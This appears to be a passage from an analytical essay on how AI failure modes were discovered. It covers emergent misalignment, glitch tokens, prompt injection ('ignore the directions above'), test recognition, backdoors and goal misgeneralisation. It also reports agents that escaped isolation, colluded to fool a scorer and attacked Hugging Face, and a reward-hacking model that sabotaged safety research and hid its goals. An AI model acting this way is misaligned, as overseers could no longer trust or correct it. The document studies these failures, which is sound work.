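Evans told Qureshi that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that predicted the result. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the team also writes that, to its knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. Both statements come from people with an interest in the discovery being new, but outsiders mostly agree. Buyl, a researcher interviewed by Quanta Magazine (2025), was shocked that such a small dataset, with nothing explicitly malicious in it, could have this effect.

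Some readers said afterwards that the result was obvious. thezvi, who collected their comments, thinks most of them were misremembering what they had believed. The exceptions he quotes are fairly vague. Colin Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but he was still surprised. Others pointed to the "Waluigi effect", an informal idea that training a model to play a good character makes it easier to bring out the opposite one. That idea did anticipate the result in a way, but it didn't suggest the specific experiment of training a model on insecure code and then asking it whom it would invite to dinner.

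### Research on fine-tuning attacks

Attack researchers were studying a specific threat, that a customer could use a company's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards. They had shown that a few harmful examples could be enough, and that even harmless-looking data sometimes worked. So threat-directed research had already found the failure if we describe it as "fine-tuning on a little bad data can make a model unsafe".

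A fair narrow description would be "a model trained on one undisclosed harmful habit gives hostile answers to harmless questions but still refuses most harmful requests". Both parts would change what a defender does. A defender who tests only whether a model refuses to help with bombs would approve the insecure-code model, and one who screens training data for violent or hateful text would find none in that model's data. OpenAI's screening accepted the team's data.

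The attack researchers' usual test would therefore have missed the narrow failure. They measured whether models complied with harmful requests because an attacker who is trying to build a bomb, for example, wants compliance and has no use for a model that praises Hitler unprompted.

In the *Peer Review File*, one *Nature* referee thought that the literature on attacking models had more or less explained the result already. The referee cited a 2024 finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, and argued that training on a narrow dataset could obviously disturb it. The team replied that its models still refuse harmful requests, so a loss of refusal can't explain their hostility. The reply seems right. Another referee called the spread from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising", but noted that other recent papers had studied how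 training on one kind of misbehaviour produces other kinds.

Some threat-directed research came very close to finding emergent misalignment. In February 2025, shortly before Betley's team published, a group led by Laurène Vaugrante described fine-tuning attacks that make a model deceive its users on chosen topics while it stays accurate on others. The deceptive models also produced more toxic content, such as hate speech and stereotypes. The timing suggests that the group worked independently of Betley's team. It had, in effect, discovered that training a model to do one kind of harm can lead it to do another. It did not show that a few thousand examples of code with undisclosed flaws are enough to cause this, or that the effect depends on the user's apparent purpose.

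Threat-directed research also came close to finding emergent misalignment. The Anthropic researchers who built the original insecure-code data were studying deceptive models, a threat about as close to this failure as any that had been named. Their data was available in January 2024, yet Evans says nobody noticed broad misalignment before November of that year, although he doesn't think it was hard to discover. Part of the reason may be that the effect is so weak in less capable models. But people using code to study deception would also naturally have looked at the code rather than at how the model behaved elsewhere.

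### Bad advice and rewarded cheating

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic later produced emergent misalignment in more realistic ways. It is unclear whether they would have done so without the earlier paper.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes experiments in which OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas besides code, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This training gave the model's own answers higher scores when they were wrong, and included no examples of bad advice. The model still became misaligned, and its reasoning occasionally referred to a "bad boy persona".

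This study would almost certainly not have taken place in the same form. Wang and colleagues set out to extend the earlier work and used 44 of its test questions. Without that work, a company would probably have had little reason to train a model to give bad advice about brakes and then ask for its views on ruling the world. A company could plausibly have rewarded wrong answers by mistake, through a faulty scoring program, and noticed the damage when it tested the model before release. But that discovery would have come from ordinary engineering.

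Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found a direction for a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. In some cases, the problem could be detected from this direction before it appeared in ordinary tests. So interpretability researchers who routinely compared models in this way might have discovered the failure. But Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, which made it much easier to pick the right direction out of about two million.

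Anthropic's November 2025 work is the best candidate for a threat-directed discovery. Nearly ten years earlier, researchers had named the danger of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at its task. As Evans describes the work to Qureshi, Anthropic trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. When the researchers gave it real work on a safety project, it tried to sabotage the research. When asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned that its real aim was reward and that it should tell the user something more acceptable.

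Evans presents this as a follow-up to his own paper, and he may give that paper too much credit. Even without it, a team worried about reward hacking would have good reasons to ask whether a model that cheats on small things will cheat on larger ones. The team would probably have tested for sabotage and lying, and the misalignment would then have been hard to miss. But it could also easily have concluded only that cheating spreads to related kinds of cheating. When OpenAI's researchers tried reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

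Another of Evans's examples suggests that a safety team might not have noticed the problem quickly. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, so that staff can measure how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. Evans says some of Anthropic's turned out to be slightly misaligned in their own right, and that the people using them had not realised. Those people were doing threat-directed research on affected models, but they were measuring something other than misalignment.

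Incidents in public use might have prompted a search too. One *Nature* referee noticed a striking similarity between the experiment and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and wondered whether emergent misalignment had occurred outside the laboratory. Evans mentions Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose hostile "Sydney" persona may have been another example. But nobody published an explanation of Sydney, so an alarming incident doesn't necessarily lead anyone to its cause.

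### How long threat-directed researchers would have taken

If emergent misalignment is described broadly, its discovery was not delayed. Attack researchers had shown before 2025 how fragile safeguards were, and Vaugrante's group had seen that training a model in one harmful behavior could lead to another.

Threat-directed research would probably have taken one to two years from February 2025 to find the failure under its narrow description. Anthropic's experiment appeared after nine months, but its researchers had the earlier paper to work from. Two trends would have helped a team without that paper. Companies were using more reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where cheating is a constant problem, and the effect was growing stronger with each generation of models. There is reason for some caution about this estimate, because threat-directed researchers had missed the effect for the ten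 months after the insecure-code data became available. The chance of that would have been only about 8 per cent if they had been finding failures like this one at a rate of three a year, and 43 per cent at one a year.

If rates of 0.5 and 1 a year are equally likely, the chance that the finding would still have been missing after three years is about 14 per cent, and the expected lead, capped at three years, is about 1.25 years. That is shorter than the leads for adversarial examples and superposition. Three years may be too long a horizon, because companies replace their models often. The chance that the finding would still have been unknown after one year is roughly even, and by then companies would have trained and released several more models without testing for it.

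Wang and colleagues soon followed up on the discovery and found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restores its normal behaviour. The seafood experiment is a reason not to rely too heavily on such repairs, since a model can seem normal in general and still misbehave in settings that resemble its training. But a company that knows about the failure can at least test its models with ordinary questions after fine-tuning them.

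### Following up anomalies in safety projects

The discovery was incidental, because the self-description project was not looking for models that turn malicious. But the project still counts as safety research, because its experiments used insecure code and hidden triggers, which are named dangers, and its data came from a study of deception. The experiments on superposition, by contrast, involved no harm of any kind. Emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence for funding undirected study. Someone could reasonably call the project undirected, since Evans says he wanted to know whether honest models could tell people about goals that nobody had meant to give them, and he was also interested in whether models have moral status. Those are broad questions about how models work. Even then, threat-directed researchers were probably only a year or two behind.

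The case is much better evidence for letting safety researchers pursue odd results. The low alignment score fitted the project's thesis that models can describe themselves, so the team could have recorded it as another success and moved on to the next behaviour. Betley instead considered that the score might accurately describe the model, and his first check took only a few questions. Evans's doubts then led to the controls, without which the result might have looked like a broken model producing nonsense.

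We can't tell from one success how much time a safety team should spend on odd results, because we don't know how many other teams have followed one up for months and found nothing important. The first check takes so little effort, though, that it would be worth making even if most odd results turned out to be unimportant. The staff who used Anthropic's helpful-only models could have made the same check at any time, but they had no low score to make them curious.

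## Other failure modes, including some that were predicted first

People who weren't looking for threats came across adversarial examples, superposition and emergent misalignment, in their narrow forms, before any threat-directed researcher had described them. But researchers described some other failures years before anyone observed them, and a security company had already privately reported at least one failure that seemed to have been discovered by accident.

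### Glitch tokens

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and tokens with related meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe how they found tokens that GPT models could not handle. They were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, building an interpretability method that searches for the prompt most likely to make a model produce a chosen word. To check whether neighbouring embeddings had related meanings, they sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. The same few strings kept appearing, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and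 "TheNitromeFan", though they were unrelated to the clusters. Many of these tokens lay near the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, though the pair had wrongly guessed that they had the shortest embeddings.

A web search for the strings explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about them. It read "SolidGoldMagikarp" back as "distribute". An older GPT-3 model answered some of the other strings with evasions or insults. Rumbelow and Watkins then asked GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary, gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 seemed to get wrong, and identified 374 problem tokens. They called about 133 of these "truly weird".

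They suspected that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from scraped web text, including online shops and gaming logs, but trained the models on more carefully chosen text, so some tokens hardly ever appeared in training. Land and Bartolo (2024) later found good evidence for this in *Fishing for Magikarp*. In most models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears, and a common setting called weight decay shrinks unused embeddings towards zero. A short embedding therefore suggests that the token was rare in training. In OLMo, whose training data is public, embedding-based measures closely tracked how often each token occurred. The model could not reproduce 191 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and 175 of those were among the 993 that the measures ranked as most suspicious.

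This was an incidental discovery from undirected study. The interpretability method could have been used in attacks, but the clusters were meant to show how the model organises words. Attack researchers had come close in 2019, when some of them published a way to search for "universal adversarial triggers", strings that make models such as GPT-2 misbehave, but they don't seem to have noticed these tokens. In early 2024 Jonas Geiping and colleagues, who were studying how to coerce language models, found several such tokens in Meta's Llama 2, as Land and Bartolo note. Such tokens had been publicly known for a year by then, so this was not an independent discovery.

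A security tester could have found the failure without interpretability by asking a model to repeat each token in turn, so a delay of about a year is plausible. At a rate of one discovery a year, there is a 5 per cent chance that the failure would still be unknown after three years, and the expected lead is just under a year.

OpenAI seems to have patched ChatGPT within weeks, but the warning had less effect on other developers. More than a year later, Land and Bartolo found such tokens in every model they tested, typically making up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. The tokens can garble a model's output and might help an attacker bypass its safeguards, though neither effect seems to have done much damage.

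### Prompt injection

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into text that a model is supposed to process as data, and the model follows them. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3 would abandon its task if the text told it to ignore the directions above and do something else. The Decoder reported that Twitter users then hijacked Remoteli.io, a GPT-3 bot that posted remote jobs and replied to people who asked about remote work. On this evidence, a curious user seems to have found the failure by accident during ordinary use, and other people spread it for fun.

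But the security company Preamble had already found the attack. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble found the weakness in tasks where GPT-3 had to classify text, and reported it to OpenAI on 3 May. OpenAI acknowledged the report within half an hour, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. It published its account on 22 September, once the attack was in the news. A day later, its researcher Jon Cefalu claimed the discovery in a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022).

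Preamble has an interest in being credited as first, and Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), which gives the same order of events, may have relied on Preamble's account. Still, Preamble's claim is specific and dated, and OpenAI could have contradicted it. Preamble's related paper is about testing language models with handmade adversarial examples, which suggests that its researchers were attacking the model on purpose.

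If so, threat-directed research found prompt injection about four months before the public did, and Goodside's discovery saved no time. Security researchers also had good reason to look for it. Programmers had known for decades that text typed into a web form could run as a database command if the software did not keep data and instructions apart, and GPT-3 received both in a single stream of text.

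If Preamble had not disclosed its finding in September, prompt injection would probably now be a standard example of an accidental discovery. Secrecy also made the finding less useful, because OpenAI knew about the problem that summer but someone building a Twitter bot on GPT-3 did not. For the people who needed the warning, Goodside's posts mattered more than Preamble's earlier finding.

### Models that recognise a test

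In March 2024 Anthropic was testing whether its new model, Claude 3 Opus, could find one sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of unrelated text. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it* reports that, according to Anthropic engineer Alex Albert, the model surprised researchers by seeming to detect that it was being tested. The test was meant to measure information retrieval, so the researchers discovered this by accident during ordinary engineering.

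Theorists already knew this danger well. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues had described it six months earlier in *Taken out of context* (2023), citing work from 2022. They call a model *situationally aware* if it knows that it is a model and can recognise whether it is being tested or is in use. If such a model had bad aims, it could behave well in a safety test and badly after release, so the test would miss the problem without anyone noticing.

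They had also started to test one ingredient of this ability, which is using facts learned in training that the prompt does not mention. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, and then asked it to respond as Pangolin, with no mention of German in the prompt. It failed when trained on one description of each chatbot but often succeeded when trained on 300 paraphrases of each description, and larger models did better. A model that can do this might also recognise a safety test from having read about it. The team thought that models at GPT-3's level had weak situational awareness at best, but expected this to change.

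Direct tests followed quickly. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists them, starting with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published later in 2024. Part of that dataset tests whether models can recognise an evaluation. A benchmark of that size takes time to build, so work on it had probably begun before the pizza test. The accident therefore brought the observation forward by some months at most, and the idea was already in print.

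The accident was also a poor guide to what researchers should measure. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with publicly available weights. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. When they used the probe to separate real conversations from test questions, it scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

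The models rarely mentioned any of this. A separate AI judge found signs of awareness in at most 6.1 per cent of any model's answers. The probe's score hardly predicted which answers these were; the rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model. Real conversations differ from test questions in style as well as purpose, so the probe may partly have been detecting style. Even so, a developer who learned about the danger only from Claude's remark might have counted such remarks and been reassured to find few.

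The problem now affects safety decisions. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included claims that it was being tested.

### Backdoors and goal misgeneralisation

Some failures were described in print as dangers before anyone had seen them in a neural network. One is the *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg started from the threat a company faces when it pays an outsider to train its network or downloads one that someone else has trained. They showed that the outsider could build a road-sign classifier that worked normally except that it read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

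Researchers would have been unlikely to discover backdoors by accident. A network with a good backdoor passes every ordinary test, and only someone who knows the trigger, or tries it by luck, sees anything wrong. Threat-directed researchers have an advantage with such failures because they can plant the backdoor themselves. Their work can also lead to accidental discoveries. Anthropic's "sleeper agents" were language models with backdoors, and the data used to train them later led Evans's team to discover emergent misalignment.

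*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an AI agent that has learned a task keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It involves no attacker. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that this was likely because a complex task contains many proxies, which are things that usually go along with the intended goal, and it is hard to know which one a trained system will pursue. In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed an experiment using a game with keys and chests, and in 2020 Hubinger proposed one using a maze.

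Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran both in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, along with a game called CoinRun, in which the agent dodges enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

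In Hubinger's maze, a mouse trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Barnett's game rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the same result.

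Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition, which separates a wrong goal from plain incompetence. Let τ be the agent's path through the new setting. They compare the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward, p_agt(τ), with its probability if the agent is an unoptimised device following a fixed rule, p_dev(τ). The agent's goal has misgeneralised if it earns little of the intended reward and yet, on average,

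p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

The behaviour makes more sense as the pursuit of something else. This comparison is too hard to compute for large systems, so it was checked in a very simple grid world.

The predictions were specific enough that a reader could have built the maze from Hubinger's proposal, and somebody did build it about two years after the original argument. But the theorists were extending a known pattern to a new kind of system. Langosco and colleagues cite the familiar comparison with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants and produced people who care more about food and love. They also note the resemblance to classifiers that rely on unreliable features of their data.

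Researchers could describe backdoors, goal misgeneralisation and the recognition of tests in advance because none of the descriptions depends on how a particular network works inside. A backdoor requires someone who controls the training and a trigger that testers won't try. Goal misgeneralisation requires two goals that earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour later. A model can cheat a safety test if it can tell the test from real use and has a reason to act differently. Researchers could work out each of these by considering who controls what and what training rewards. This reasoning would not lead anyone to expect that a network will arrange five features in a pentagon, or that a model trained to write insecure code will say it wants to dine with Nazis.

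### Coordination in a cyber evaluation

A danger that has had a name for years can still surprise the people who first see it on a large scale. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to communicate. They worked together on schemes to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

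The evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill, not cooperation. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says she had assumed a few agents had escaped separately. She was also surprised that agents would risk failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

Researchers had already listed collusion between AI systems as a danger, including in the 2025 study of failures that several safety techniques might share. But theorists had not expected it to happen in this setting and on this scale. OpenAI has described earlier incidents during training, so July may not have been the first time anyone saw something similar.

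A team that set out to test for collusion would have given many agents a possible way to communicate and a shared reason to cheat. Someone would probably have run such a test at scale within a year, though this is little more than a guess. The accidental discovery gave Hugging Face no advance warning, because the agents revealed their coordination by attacking it. The discovery may still have warned companies that had not yet run so many agents at once.

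### Comparing the cases

The table gives separate delays for the broad and narrow descriptions where the delays differ. For prompt injection, backdoors and goal misgeneralisation, the delay is zero because threat-directed researchers found or described the failure first.

| Failure mode | Incidental find | Threat-directed route | Estimated delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Szegedy's team, studying what image networks learn | Evasion of spam and malware detectors | Broad: none. Narrow: 1–3 years | High for broad, moderate for narrow |
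| Superposition | Researchers cataloguing neurons | Audits for deception, or work on robustness | Broad: about 3 years. Narrow: 4–10 years | Low |
| Emergent misalignment | Safety researchers studying whether models can describe themselves | Fine-tuning attacks, or work on reward hacking | Broad: none. Narrow: 1–2 years | Moderate |
| Glitch tokens | Rumbelow and Watkins, building an interpretability method | Attack searches, or a test of every token | About 1 year | Low |
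| Prompt injection | Goodside's public examples, after Preamble's private report | Preamble's tests of GPT-3 | None | Moderate |
| Recognition of tests | Retrieval test of Claude 3 Opus | Tests of situational awareness | Less than a year | Fairly high |
| Coordination among agents | OpenAI's cyber evaluation | Tests designed to detect collusion | Less than a year | Low |
| Backdoors | None | Study of outsourced training | None | High |
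| Goal misgeneralisation | None | Argument in 2019, experiments in 2021 | None | High |

The table suggests that threat-directed researchers quickly find failures that an adversary could exploit or a theorist could name, but are slower to find facts about a network's internal structure or about how training generalises. This is roughly right, but two cases don't fit. Goal misgeneralisation is a fact about generalisation, and theorists identified it first. An attacker could exploit invisible changes to a photograph, but security researchers were not the first to find them. Attackers had little to gain from fooling image networks in 2013, so it seems to matter whether a failure is worth exploiting at the time.

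The reasoning here can also become circular, since we may say that a theorist could have predicted a failure only because we know that one did. A fairer criterion is whether someone could describe the failure knowing only the goals of the people and systems involved, what they control and what they can observe, without any facts about the inside of a network. Prompt injection, models recognizing tests and coordination among agents meet this criterion, while the narrow versions of adversarial examples, superposition and emergent misalignment do not.

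Glitch tokens suggest that a failure can be predictable without anyone predicting it. Anyone who knew that a company had built its vocabulary from one body of text and trained its model on another could have deduced, without looking inside the model, that some tokens would go almost unused in training. But nobody seems to have published that deduction before Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by accident.

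Naming a failure also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for it in time. Theorists had described AI systems recognizing tests and colluding with each other, but evaluators found both behaviors while testing for something else. The theorists' work still helped people understand what they were seeing, and without it they might have dismissed Claude's remark about the pizza sentence as an amusing quirk.

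Very few cases support the pattern. Backdoors and goal misgeneralisation are in the comparison only because somebody predicted them, so they can't count as evidence that such failures get predicted. Threat-directed researchers found or described three of the other seven first. If we say that glitch tokens fail the criterion, exactly those three pass it. The chance of this match would be 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent, if the criterion were irrelevant. If we say that glitch tokens pass, four failures pass, including those three, and the chance of a match at least that good is 4 in 35, or 11 per cent, under the same assumption.

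Even those figures are too favourable, because they aren't corrected for selection and hindsight bias. The seven cases are not a random sample, and anyone who applies the criterion to them already knows who found each failure. In a better test, people would read descriptions of newly reported failures, without being told who discovered them, and judge which ones somebody could have described in advance.

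## Evidence from other sciences on directed and undirected research

Nine failure modes are too few to show how often undirected study finds what directed research would miss. Funders of weapons and medical research have asked a similar question since the 1960s, with hundreds of discoveries or hundreds of thousands of grants to count. The best-known answers range from almost nothing to about 70 per cent, largely because the researchers counted different things.

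### Project Hindsight

In 1965 the US Department of Defense began studying whether the research it paid for was being used in its weapons. The armed services had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and some people thought they could spend less by relying on research supported by NASA and the National Science Foundation. The department's own staff traced the discoveries, and *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, gives the final results.

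Teams of military and civilian specialists examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. They compared each with the equipment it replaced to identify new science or technology. They then traced each advance back through interviews, starting with the engineers, until they reached whoever had the original idea. Each new idea, together with the work that first showed it was feasible, counted as one *event*. The teams documented 710 events, which the office estimated was between a third and half of what a more exhaustive search would have found.

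They classified 91 per cent of the events as technology, such as the development of a new material, and 9 per cent as science. Nearly all the science was directed, meaning it started from a practical problem. Undirected research started from an observation of nature, and its results went to other scientists. In a 1967 summary for the journal *Science*, Chalmers Sherwin, who oversaw the project, and Raymond Isenson, who directed it, credited undirected science with 0.3 per cent of the events, or about two out of 710.

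Part of the reason is that the teams recorded only what was new since the older equipment, so they left out any science that both generations relied on. They also ignored most technology from before 1945 and science from before 1935. For example, they didn't count Newton's laws, though every missile depended on them. The final report acknowledges this, and calls it doubtful that anyone who knew no wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. Sherwin and Isenson likewise wrote that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

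Politicians paid less attention to the caveats. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) reports that contract research with a set purpose became fashionable in the United States after Hindsight. It quotes President Lyndon Johnson, who said in 1966 that a great deal of basic research had been done and it was time "to zero in on the targets".

### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research in American universities, sponsored its own study by the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) examined five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (used for memory in early computers), and matrix isolation (a way for chemists to trap reactive molecules in a frozen gas to study them).

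For each innovation, the researchers charted the main events that led to it, going back as far as the 1850s. They attributed about 70 per cent of the events to research with no practical mission, and the rest to mission-oriented research or development. The research with no practical mission peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

### Why Hindsight and TRACES disagree

TRACES looked much further back. It found that 70 per cent of the events without a mission had already happened 20 years before an innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. A study that looked back only 20 years would therefore miss a much larger share of the undirected work than of the mission-oriented work.

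The table applies these figures to 100 imaginary events, 70 of them undirected, on the assumption that the other 30 were spread over time like mission-oriented research.

| Look-back before the innovation | Undirected events found | Other events found | Undirected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10.5 | 11.4 | 48% |
| 20 years | 21 | 18.6 | 53% |
| 30 years | 49 | 23.4 | 68% |
| No limit | 70 | 30 | 70% |

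The shares for short look-backs are probably too high, because some of the other events were development, which tends to come last. But even with a ten-year look-back, undirected research has a share of nearly half, and Hindsight's look-back was usually longer. So the look-back can't by itself explain a figure of 0.3 per cent.

The definition of an event probably matters more. Hindsight counted many small engineering steps, such as producing better steel for a howitzer, and gave each the same weight as the transistor. The office argued that a weapon needs all its parts, because a transistor is of little use in a missile's computer if the other components are too bulky. That is true, but giving every step equal weight makes the percentages depend on how many engineering steps there were. If one undirected discovery made 99 engineering improvements possible, it would get 1 per cent of the credit,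 even though none of them could have happened without it. TRACES concentrated on key scientific events, which favours science.

The studies also defined undirected research differently. Hindsight excluded from it any work that was clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission. A physicist's curiosity-driven work inside a defence programme could therefore count as directed. By a similar rule, the 2022 experiments on superposition might count as directed, because the company that ran them had a wider safety programme.

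Finally, each sponsor chose cases that suited the kind of research it paid for. The Department of Defense picked weapons, where possible ones with a comparable predecessor. Engineers can often improve an existing weapon without new science. The National Science Foundation's study included two research tools, the electron microscope and matrix isolation. These choices could have affected the results even if both sponsors were honest. The Hindsight report says that the choice of weapons would influence its findings.

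How far back we look affects the AI cases too. The Cagliari group's gradient attack looks like purely threat-directed work if we start in 2013, but if we go back to 2002, we find that it also depends on Golland's research into how classifiers work.

### Advances in heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps doubted that lessons from weapons applied to medicine. In 1975 they sent a preliminary report of their own study to the National Heart and Lung Institute, a US government funder of medical research, and they published the study in 1976.

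According to Grant and colleagues, Comroe and Dripps asked 40 physicians to list the most important advances in heart and lung medicine, then had another 40 to 50 specialists vote on the list. The top ten included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and intensive care units. With the help of 144 consultants, Comroe and Dripps identified 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had needed, such as blood typing and anaesthesia in the case of heart surgery. They examined about 4,000 scientific articles and selected 529 as essential.

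The two of them classified 62 per cent of the essential articles as basic research, the figure people usually quote. But they called research basic if it tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, so a study of how a particular disease damages the heart could qualify. A better estimate for undirected research is the 41 per cent of articles that were not clinically oriented. An article counted as clinically oriented if it mentioned an interest in diagnosing, treating or preventing a disorder, even briefly, unless the mention came only in speculation at the end. Some scientists driven by curiosity probably added a sentence about patients to please a funder, while others who did have patients in mind may not have mentioned them, so the true share could be higher or lower.

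The selection of articles is a more serious problem. Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, called the study unscientific. Comroe and Dripps didn't explain how they chose the physicians, how many of those they approached replied, or how the specialists voted. Outside reviewers given some of the lists picked an average of 8.4 essential articles from each, whereas Comroe and Dripps picked 6.7 from the same lists. Nobody reported how often the reviewers and the two men chose the same articles.

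Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They surveyed more than 1,700 people in the field to identify its leading advances, but could not find a consistent way to decide what knowledge each advance had needed. One example is giving steroids to women at risk of premature birth, which helps the baby's lungs mature. Doctors had known about the treatment for some time, but it became widespread only after statisticians combined the results of several trials. A strict list of what the treatment needed would therefore include a statistical method, and it is hard to say where such a list should stop.

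They turned to citations instead. For five advances, they collected recent articles, found the older articles these cited, and kept the most-cited 5 per cent. They repeated this until they had four generations of articles. Only 2 to 21 per cent of the research they found was basic.

Grant and colleagues' result shows that the 62 per cent depends heavily on how researchers choose and classify the articles. It does not clearly refute Comroe and Dripps, and Grant and colleagues warn against reading too much into it. Their method reached back only about 17 years, which TRACES suggests is too short to catch most undirected work. Because it kept only the most cited articles, it would also miss an obscure paper that mattered to one crucial experiment.

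### Medical grants and later patents

More recent studies avoid asking experts what was essential. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) followed 365,380 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), almost all that it awarded between 1980 and 2007, and found that 31 per cent produced research that private companies later cited in patents.

The aim of a grant made surprisingly little difference to whether it led to patents. According to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology press release, *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), about 35 per cent of grants directed at a disease led to patents, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The press release also says the researchers found no significant difference between basic and applied grants. This comparison is fairer to undirected research than Hindsight's, because it starts from the grants rather than from products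 that somebody had already decided to build. But a patent may cite research only as background reading, and the count treats a minor patent the same as an important drug.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) came closer to measuring what would have happened without the money. Most NIH institutes cover a disease or part of the body. Committees of scientists rank the applications, and each institute funds them in that order until its budget runs out. Applications that just miss the cut-off are about as good as those that just succeed. If a research area has ten applications near the cut-off, it can expect about five to succeed. If seven do, the area has received two extra grants more or less by luck.

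Azoulay and colleagues compared research areas that were lucky in getting NIH funding with areas that were not, and estimated that an extra $10 million for an area leads to 2.7 more private-sector patents there. They also found that half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

That finding shows that judging a grant only by its stated target can miss half of its practical results. The missed results weren't necessarily accidents, though. Most NIH money goes to basic research, and a cancer institute that funds a general study of how cells signal to each other may fully expect it to help with other diseases. The finding is much weaker evidence about undirected research, because every grant in the comparison came from an institute with a medical mission.

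In 2018 Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy, used examples from Robert Merton's archives to describe four types of serendipity. Targeted research can solve a problem it was not aimed at, or solve its intended problem by an unexpected route. Untargeted research can solve a problem that people already have, or one that arises only later. Emergent misalignment fits the first type best, since safety researchers found it while studying something else. Szegedy's altered photographs came from untargeted research and became a practical concern mainly as companies began to rely on image networks.

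### From inventions to dangers

Apart from the 2019 study of NIH funding, these studies trace which research people used but don't estimate what would have happened without it. A chart that leads from the electron microscope back to a physics paper shows that the paper contributed, but not how soon somebody else would have written it or whether engineers could have found another way. Even the NIH study estimates only the effect of changing the funding for an area of medicine, not the effect of losing one discovery or all undirected research. None of these studies gives a value for the discovery rate r in the earlier model.

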